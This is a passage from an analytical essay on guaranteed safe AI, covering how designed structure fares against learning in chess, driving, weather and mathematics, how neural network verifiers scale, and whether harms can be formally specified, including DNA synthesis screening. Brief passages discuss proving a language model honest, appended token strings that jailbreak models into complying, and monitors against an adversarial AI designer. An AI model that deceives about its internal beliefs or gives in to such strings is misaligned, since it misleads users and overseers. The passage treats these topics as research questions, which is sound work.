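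The same transformer was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence is too weak for that label, since online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. The strongest searchless network they know of also learned by imitating a search. When they trained a version of it on puzzles alone, it became much better at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in games.

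More search still helps, with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one engine rose from 1,658 Elo with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller copy of its network reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, so search did not make up for the weaker network.

By late 2026 every leading chess engine combined search with a trained network, but it was still unclear how much an engine should rely on each. Stockfish, which pairs a small network with very fast search, won its twelfth consecutive season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in April, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the previous season's final it beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports that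 Leela, with a new transformer, beat Stockfish in the final of one of the championship's cup events.

The rules and the search make part of an engine verifiable, because they guarantee legal play and can prove a forced win. If a search covers every possible reply and all of them end in checkmate, a program that contains only the rules can check the tree of moves. In most positions, though, the search stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's evaluations. The search still makes the engine stronger in those positions, but it doesn't make the evaluations any easier to verify.

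### Driving

Engineers traditionally divided a self-driving system into modules for perceiving the road, predicting what other road users will do and planning a path, and chose what information each module passed to the next. End-to-end training adjusts the whole network, including the part that reads the sensors, to reduce errors in the final driving decision.

Tesla abandoned most of its modular code for this approach. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular system had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". His example, reported by Teslarati, is a car that must choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for every such choice,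 but a network can learn from how people drive. Elluswamy also argues, in a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, that nobody can cleanly define what perception should pass to planning.

Waymo, Google's sister company, has moved in the same direction but kept more structure. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third predicts how other road users will move and proposes a path. Waymo trains all three together, so its system is end-to-end too. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that the term describes how engineers train a system and does not rule out modules.

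Among other things, Waymo gave up handwritten descriptions of the scene, in which programmers chose what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, speed and turn signal. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so the network now learns most of what to record. It must still output objects and the road layout in a readable form, which engineers can compare with what was actually there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company still uses detailed maps, but only as another input that the car weighs against its sensor data.

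Waymo also kept a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, with the major difference that it is itself based on AI. Waymo's account does not include a proof that the layer catches every violation, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a proof for its own rule under stated assumptions. The structure Waymo kept makes the car easier to test, but does not by itself make it verified. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, defends the structure by saying that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no reload button.

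This partly structured system has a good safety record. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together the figures imply about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers the data promising but narrow, because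 Waymo operates in few places.

Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few unsupervised miles to show whether their injury-crash rate is closer to Waymo's or to that of human drivers. In July 2026 the company said that they had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" meant causing an injury, drivers who crashed at Waymo's benchmark rate for humans, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, would have a 24 per cent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. At Waymo's own rate the chance would be 77 per cent.

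Tesla has far more data from cars with a person at the wheel, but those figures measure the person and the software together. City driving also rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles in Tesla's reports within a year (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*), which could raise the crash rate even if the software stayed the same. Even a fair comparison of Tesla's and Waymo's fleets would not isolate the effect of modular design, because Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo adds lidar, radar and maps. To isolate it, one company would have to run both designs on the same cars and roads.

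### Weather forecasting

Built-in knowledge should be most likely to help in weather forecasting, where much of the knowledge is physics. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between cells. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a cell, so scientists approximate them with formulas they tune by hand.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of these equations. It learned from about four decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. It was more accurate than the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90 per cent of 1,380 test measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A year later DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the centre's equivalent physical system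 on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

Both models still depended on physical modelling done outside them, much as the chess transformer depended on search done outside it. They learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists had made by fitting a physical model to observations, and they started each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that came from such a model.

NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, keeps the equations inside the forecasting system. In simplified form, each step is

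new state = old state + Δt × (F + N)

where Δt is the length of the step, F is the change that the known equations of air movement predict, and N is a network's estimate of everything else, such as clouds and rain. The researchers trained N through the equations, so that it learned to work with F over many steps. N replaced the hand-tuned formulas and F survived. NeuralGCM roughly matched ECMWF's physical ensemble for forecasts of up to 15 days, and it could also simulate several decades of climate when given the temperature of the sea surface. Its developers warned that it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

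Keeping the equations, then, brought no clear advantage in ordinary accuracy. But in 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and found that the ECMWF's physical model consistently beat GraphCast and other learned models, which tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. This weakness would not show up in an average over thousands of ordinary days.

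Forecasters have responded by using both kinds of model. ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physical one since February 2025. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA introduced an ensemble that combines 31 physical and 31 learned forecasts, and reported that the combination outperformed either set alone.

The equations in F help only partly with verification. A scientist can check each term against known physics and test whether the program solves the equations correctly. Neither check bounds the forecast error, because N also contributes to every step and small errors in the starting conditions grow. People still judge all of these models by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather.

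### Competition mathematics

In mathematics, the designed structure is a proof language such as Lean, in which a small program accepts or rejects every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean in July 2024 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

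A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Their language models reasoned and wrote in ordinary language, so a formal proof language was apparently no longer necessary for this level of performance. But the start-up Harmonic also solved five problems, with Lean proofs, using Aristotle, a system that reasons informally to propose intermediate results and then proves them formally. By 2026 the olympiad had become so easy for the strongest systems that it no longer distinguished between them.

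The formal systems no longer have to think in the proof language, but they kept the checker, which is clearly valuable for verification. A reader of an informal solution has to look for mistakes, and OpenAI relied on former medallists to grade its model's answers. With a Lean proof, readers need only confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and trust the checker. The 2025 results show no loss in the number of problems solved, although they do not show how much extra computation the formal proofs required.

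### What tends to survive

| Field | Structure that survived | Structure that developers replaced | Does the survivor help verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules and explicit search | Handwritten evaluation | For legal play and forced wins; elsewhere it only adds strength |
| Driving, at Waymo | Readable objects, maps and a separate check on paths | Many small modules and handwritten descriptions | It makes testing easier but proves nothing by itself |
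| Weather | Physical models for training data and starting conditions; equations of motion in hybrids | Hand-tuned cloud formulas in hybrids; all equations in learned models | For the equations, not for the forecast |
| Mathematics | The proof checker, in formal systems | The need to reason in formal language | For every accepted proof |

These cases suggest a pattern in which exact rules, search and checkers survive while learning replaces hand-coded judgement. Several facts do not fit it.

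Hand-coded judgement has partly returned to Stockfish. Version 18, released in 2026, gives the network extra inputs that describe which pieces are under threat. Stockfish's developers credit these inputs with more accurate evaluations. The version gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, but its search also improved, so the inputs' share of the gain is unclear. People now choose what information about threats the network receives, and the network learns how much each threat matters. The search also contains judgement, in rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention. *Chessformer* notes that the project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. It also found that replacing Leela's network with a differently designed one of almost the same size added more than 100 Elo, so human ideas about architecture still matter.

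GraphCast, a network without the equations of fluid motion built in, forecast ordinary weather better than a program based on them, even though those equations are among the most exact knowledge people have about any practical problem. The rules of chess are complete and take very little computation to apply, whereas no computer can solve the atmosphere's equations in full detail. Any forecasting program therefore has to approximate them, and a learned approximation can beat a designed one.

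Checkers are not essential either, as the informal mathematics systems showed. Developers still use them where somebody wants assurance, and they reduce capability little because they leave the network free to find its answer however it can. Structure inside the network can reduce capability far more, as it does in weight-sparse language models, although interpretable models for noisy tabular data often lose only a few percentage points of accuracy.

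A more cautious version of the pattern would be that structure reduces capability only slightly when it is complete, takes few resources to apply and does not dictate how the system makes its judgements. This favours guards and proof checkers over designs that prescribe how an AI should represent the world. It offers limited reassurance about general-purpose AI, because chess and formal mathematics have exact definitions of a legal move and a valid proof, while most tasks people give a general-purpose AI have no such definition.

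### What would settle the question

No field has yet provided a clean test for general-purpose AI. In such a test, researchers would train two families of models on the same data, one with the designed structure and one without, over a wide range of computing power. Independent testers would then compare them on tasks chosen after training, including rare and unfamiliar ones, because averages can mislead, as the weather records show. To justify its use, the structure would also have to let someone prove, or at least reliably predict, an important property that nobody could establish for the models without it.

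Whether the gap grows with scale would matter more than its size at any one scale. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubled every two years, a structured model that always needed twice as much computing power as a black-box model would reach each level of ability two years later. One that always needed 1,000 times as much would be about 20 years late. If the multiple grew with scale, the structured model would fall further behind over time. In the closest existing experiment, Guide Labs' test of its concept layer, the performance gap did not grow with scale, but the layer established no safety property.

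One structured system that met these conditions and stayed within a small constant factor of its rival would refute the claim that competitive AI must give up designed structure. Repeated failures to build one would make the claim more likely but wouldn't prove it, because someone might still find a better design.

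## How large a neural network can be verified, and for what?

Developers could avoid the performance loss that comes with designed structure by training a network however they liked, then proving things about the finished network without changing it. The controller in the crosswind example was verified this way. How far the method extends depends on the size of the network and, at least as much, on the property to be proved.

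### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never falls below −0.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number with the range it could take. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. This gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. The range is sound, meaning that y never leaves it, but it includes values below −0.5, so it doesn't prove the claim. The method doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same sum. When h₂ is 1, a + b must be 2, so h₁ is 2, not 0.

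One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If a + b ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ lies between 0 and 1, so y does too. If a + b ≥ 1, then h₁ ≥ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1, so y ≥ 0. In both cases y ≥ 0, which is stronger than the required property. The true range of y is 0 to 1, because in the second case y is exactly (a + b) − (a + b − 1) = 1.

The other remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. If the input x of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

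ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. For h₂, x is a + b − 1, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₂ ≤ (a + b)/2. Since a + b is never negative, h₁ equals a + b. Therefore y ≥ (a + b) − (a + b)/2 = (a + b)/2, which is at least 0, and this time no split was needed. But the line is only an approximation. At a + b = 1 it allows h₂ to be as high as 0.5 when h₂ is really 0, and such errors build up over many units and layers.

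The weakness of plain intervals matters in practice. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares the NNV3 verifier with a commercial one on 40 questions about whether the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks satisfy given properties. The commercial tool could use only intervals for this kind of question and proved none of the properties. NNV3, which tracks how values depend on one another, proved 19, in less than a second each on average.

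### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine both remedies. They pass bounds through the whole network, a step called bound propagation, and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise they pick an undecided ReLU unit, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, and split the problem into two branches, one for each sign. The verifier computes tighter bounds for each branch. It closes a branch if the bounds prove the property or show that the branch is impossible, and otherwise splits it again. If it finds an input that violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample.

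For a ReLU network this procedure eventually gives an answer, because a network with every unit fixed is a single linear formula. But n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ branches. At a million branches a second, checking them all would take about 18 minutes for 30 units and about 36,500 years for 60.

Good bounds usually close most branches long before that. Verifiers can also store combinations of decisions they have found to be impossible. In the example, h₁ cannot be off while h₂ is on, since a + b would have to be below 0 and above 1 at once. Such a combination remains impossible when the verifier checks the same property on a smaller set of inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) made a verifier up to 1.9 times faster by reusing these combinations across related checks.

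Better verification algorithms are unlikely to make every network fast to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly determine whether a given formula can be true, and no known algorithm does that for every formula. The result doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained network.

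### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

Katz and colleagues also verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which each have 300 neurons and five inputs. One property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Some of these proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished.

The same ACAS Xu questions are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 24 main sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and many of its proofs took about two seconds. A quarter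 of the properties were false.

Over the 24 sets α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, but it also settled 91 per cent of the rest. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
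|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advice given | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label does not change | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | The label does not change | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label does not change | 139 | 38 | 23 |
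| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The picture shows a car at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label does not change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the TinyImageNet proofs took between 20 and 35 seconds on a single graphics chip. The questions about VGG16, a well-known design from 2014, covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them.

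*Bounding the Black Box* states that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and cites the NP-completeness result as the reason. That is hard to reconcile with these results, since VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU units. The statement fits the exact solvers of 2017, which treated the network as one large logical problem. But the difficulty depends on the number of undecided units, not the total. If only tiny changes to one picture are allowed, most units stay on or stay off, and the bounds can handle many of the others without splitting them into separate cases. A network with a few hundred neurons can therefore be harder to verify over its whole input range than VGG16 is for tiny changes to one photograph.

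The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to whether it can be verified. Nobody proved anything about the traffic-sign classifiers, although they are about a hundredth of the size of VGG16. Their weights and activations can only be +1 or −1, so a small change in the input can flip a unit's output to the opposite value.

Memory is a more immediate limit than the number of weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the α,β-CROWN verifier across two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations almost halved the memory per GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for one very wide layer. However, it forced the verifier to use plain intervals in places, which loosened the bounds on a six-layer network by about 750. Bounds that loose would make almost any property unprovable.

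Dividing only the weights among chips left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. It didn't help with branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU unit take up most of the memory. For a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes among chips, which they have not yet done.

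### How far to trust the word "proved"

Verifiers are themselves complicated programs, and some make mistakes. The 2026 competition penalized wrong answers and missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with none.

A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers of the question set had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught. ACT also gave ten penalised answers elsewhere. Until someone checks its proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

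Many verifiers also have the rounding problem that Hatfield-Dodds described, so a property they prove by a very narrow margin may fail in the real program. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a robustness proof covers

Most of these proofs about images concern local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not alter its label. For a picture x₀ with label c, the verifier proves that the network assigns the label c to every picture x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. In the transformer questions, ε is 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital picture. There are far too many allowed pictures to test them all. But moving the camera slightly changes the pixels along every sharp edge by far more than one step, and the proof no longer applies.

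The 18 results for VGG16 also cover only inputs close to 18 particular pictures, and a user's picture will almost certainly not be near any of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether a network is robust across its inputs generally. A globally robust classifier could still be consistently wrong. For example, a network that labels every picture a dog is robust because its answer never changes.

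People choose to verify robustness partly because they can define it. Bollig points out that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one.

Verifiers can also check properties that specify more of what a network should do, but usually only on small networks. Tumlin and colleagues tested whether two networks that predict people's income, each with at most 50 hidden neurons, would give the same answer if only a sensitive attribute changed. They proved this for 87 to 89 per cent of the people in their sample, in under a second per person. When they also let the other facts about a person vary by up to 0.10, the share fell to 22 to 27 per cent, and the slower network needed about 99 seconds per person.

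NNV3 can also check whether rounding a network's weights to save memory would change its answers. With one layer's weights rounded roughly as 8-bit storage would round them, it proved that the label stayed the same for 69 of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

### Transformers and honesty

VGG16 has slightly more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, so the number of parameters cannot be the only obstacle to verifying language models. Another obstacle is their transformer architecture, whose attention layers multiply varying quantities together. A split makes a ReLU unit exactly linear, but no number of splits makes a product linear.

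For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the product x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1. Splitting the range into two equal parts lowers the limit to 0.5, four parts lower it to 0.375, and eight lower it to 0.3125. Further splitting brings the limit closer to 0.25 but never all the way. A transformer contains many such products.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes earlier robustness certificates for language networks, including DeepT, a method for transformers. In the 2026 competition, the strongest credible result for image transformers is the 123 proofs out of 200. Those networks have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Because transformers are hard to verify, the designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component. They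 also left out the pictures for which a proof was easy, which made the test harder. NNV3 does not yet handle attention.

In early work on language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier called CORA. CORA encloses all the values a layer could produce in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre plus adjustable terms. Different values can share these terms, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependence between them that intervals lose.

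Some of the competition's problems already concern language, but a proof can cover only part of the system. In one set, a language model turns medical questions, or questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies each list. The designers generated paraphrases of a question and drew a box around the resulting points, and the verifier checked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, and paraphrases the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. Many points in the box may also correspond to no sentence, so the counterexamples that verifiers found for 662 of the 1,080 boxes are not necessarily inputs a person could produce by typing.

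Honesty is much harder. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a language model never answers "yes" when it internally represents the answer as "no". Let d be a number calculated from the model's activations that is high when the model represents a statement as true and low when it represents it as false. Let s be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". A crude version of honesty would then be:

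for every prompt x in X, if d(x) > 1 then s(x) > 0, and if d(x) < −1 then s(x) < 0

A verifier could in principle search for a prompt that breaks this rule, just as it searches for values of a and b that make y less than −0.5. But a proof that no such prompt exists would show that the model is honest only if d measures what the model believes. If d measured whether a statement sounds familiar, for instance, the proof could be valid even though the model was dishonest. Interpretability researchers cannot yet guarantee that a measure like d tracks what a model believes.

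The set X is also a problem, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and no small box around one prompt contains a useful share of them. Finally, real answers are longer than one word, and each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a 500-token answer would therefore have to compute bounds through the network 500 times while allowing for every token the model might have generated at earlier steps. The compact proofs described earlier, which use knowledge of a network's mechanism, might shorten parts of this calculation, but so far they cover only very small transformers.

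### Training networks to be easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For all a and b between 0 and 1, the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

gives exactly the same output as the earlier example. Its only hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic immediately gives the exact range for y, from 0 to 1, without a split or a sloping line.

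Certified training pushes a network towards weights of this convenient kind. *Position*, a paper that calls formal methods the principled foundation of safe AI, likewise proposes using them to guide training as well as to check its result. One common method minimises

(1 − w) × L(attack) + w × L(bound)

where L(attack) is the network's error on the worst nearby input that a quick search can find, and L(bound) is the error it would make if its outputs took the worst values that interval arithmetic allows. A larger w makes proofs easier but restricts the network more.

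Networks trained for certification are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best networks trained for certification. When each pixel value may change by up to two steps of brightness, one such network labels 83.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier can prove that 66.0 per cent keep their correct label under every allowed change. With up to eight steps, the figures drop to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

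A wider version of the first network is more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 85.4 per cent, but it was proven robust on fewer of them, at 60.3 per cent. It may not be less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the true figure could be as high as 74.6 per cent. Over six networks and 60,000 questions, the verifier spent about 35 days of computing time on cases that it never settled. Even networks trained to be verifiable are therefore hard for the best verifier to check, and their accuracy would not be competitive for most uses.

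### A result that would change the picture

We would learn little about frontier language models by proving that a larger image classifier is locally robust. A better test would use a property that people can already state exactly, that matters for safety, and that neither sampling nor a simple guard could establish. For example, researchers could take 1,000 harmful requests that a model refuses and try to prove that no string of ten tokens, appended to any of them, makes the model start its answer by agreeing to help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ such strings, far too many to test, and users have repeatedly found strings of this general kind that make models comply.

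The model would have to be an ordinary language model with several billion parameters, about 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the competition, and at least as capable as similar models not trained for verification. The verifier would have to output a proof that a small program could check. Researchers would also need to repeat the result on increasingly large models and show that the computation needed for the proof grows roughly in line with the computation needed to run the model. If it grew exponentially, success at eight billion parameters would give no reason to expect success on frontier models.

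## Can the properties that matter be written down?

It is easy to define whether a model starts its answer by agreeing to help, but much harder to define whether that answer later contributes to somebody's death. A proof about the second property would need a specification of the harm and a world model that connects the model's words to it. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think nobody can supply either for the harms people fear most.

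### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson published a detailed version of this criticism in 2024, in response to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson starts from the point that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from 50 to 40 per cent.

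To prove more, engineers would have to model the physical world, and Dickson doubts they can where living things are involved. Biology has no complete set of rules to calculate from. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce more than a million petabytes.

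Social harms are even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads disinformation depends on who repeats it and where, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. Dickson concludes that engineers will at best prove things about rough approximations, and that such proofs are not guarantees about the world.

### Bounds instead of simulations

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied in early 2025 that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Ammann's proposal relies on sound over-approximation, meaning a model that allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. If the model allows no harmful outcomes, none will happen in reality.

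Steve Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Its total energy is

½mv² + ½kx²

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. Without an outside push, this total never rises. Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram and the stiffness is at least 100 newtons per metre. Engineers know only that the weight starts within 0.1 metres of its resting position and moves at no more than 0.2 metres a second. Then x² can never exceed 0.1² + 0.2²/100, or 0.0104, so the weight never moves more than about 0.102 metres from rest. They need neither a simulation nor exact starting data to prove this.

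The reply works for systems of this kind. But the limit no longer holds if somebody pushes the weight, because an over-approximation is sound only if it includes everything relevant. Other commenters also doubted that a large neural network or a human mind obeys any such convenient law. Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but she does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

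Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. For instance, an AI that designs bridges could be required to prove that each design follows the rules human engineers use. One commenter objects that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agrees that today's rules may not withstand a powerful adversary and wants stricter ones.

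The level of detail in the model matters as well. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Power supplies never fail in a simple circuit diagram, so it would be easy to use one to "prove" that the ship keeps its power. A proof from basic physics would be infeasible. Somebody has to choose a level of detail in between and list the faults it covers.

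Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, relies on a monitor and a backup controller in case the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a monitor would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, as the plant certificate showed, and a monitor can test the model as long as errors in it become visible before harm occurs.

Learned world models make this harder. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that these models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions and causal links that a safety argument needs. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how the risk would change if visibility suddenly got worse.

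### A DNA synthesiser

Both sides use the example of a machine that makes DNA to order and must not make anything dangerous. They often disagree because they have different specifications in mind. Dickson, like Hatfield-Dodds, is thinking of a proof of harmlessness, which Dickson says would require simulating human bodies for years. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark wanted a machine that could make only sequences on an approved list, and never proposed deciding automatically which sequences are harmful. Dickson's reading had some basis, though, because Dalrymple and colleagues had discussed proving that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit.

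A rule about a list is easy to state. If D is a list of dangerous stretches of DNA, each 30 letters long, the rule is:

for every order s, if any 30-letter stretch of s is in D, the machine does not make s

An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 such stretches, and the program looks up each one. A proof that the program does this correctly covers every possible order and requires no knowledge of biology.

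*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a working system of this type. Its list contains stretches of known hazards and, for some of them, variants that biologists predict would work the same way. The researchers ran it on real orders totalling 67 million letters of DNA. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and every gene it would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched.

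Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found rigorous proofs of the underlying cryptography but no precise statement of the whole system's security goals. They reconstructed four goals, checked the system's protocols with a formal tool, and found that its servers never learned who was contacting them. This could help an attacker get around the limits that keep its hazard list secret. The next version fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's developers replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, since most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and the tool that showed the system missed a goal could not settle whether that goal mattered.

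The program also has to control the machine. Baum and colleagues note that no software can stop a synthesiser that opts out of screening, unless the hardware prevents it from opting out. Tegmark and Omohundro would add hardware that erases its keys if someone tampers with it. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof, and expects verification to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests tying the proof to the machine cryptographically, but agrees that people would still have to trust the hardware.

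### From a list to a pandemic

A list covers only what somebody put on it. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but it may still have the same function. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs, recently updated to catch such redesigns, on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgrades improved the other two. List-based screening has therefore held up better than one might expect. But a later version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that protein design will gradually make such screening less effective, and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that a harmful construct need not contain any sequence from a known pathogen.

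A better rule would forbid sequences based on what they do. This requires a model that predicts function from sequence and a definition of harmful functions. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that the problem is more tractable than the number of possible proteins suggests, because physics and chemistry prevent most of them from working. It recommends starting with toxins.

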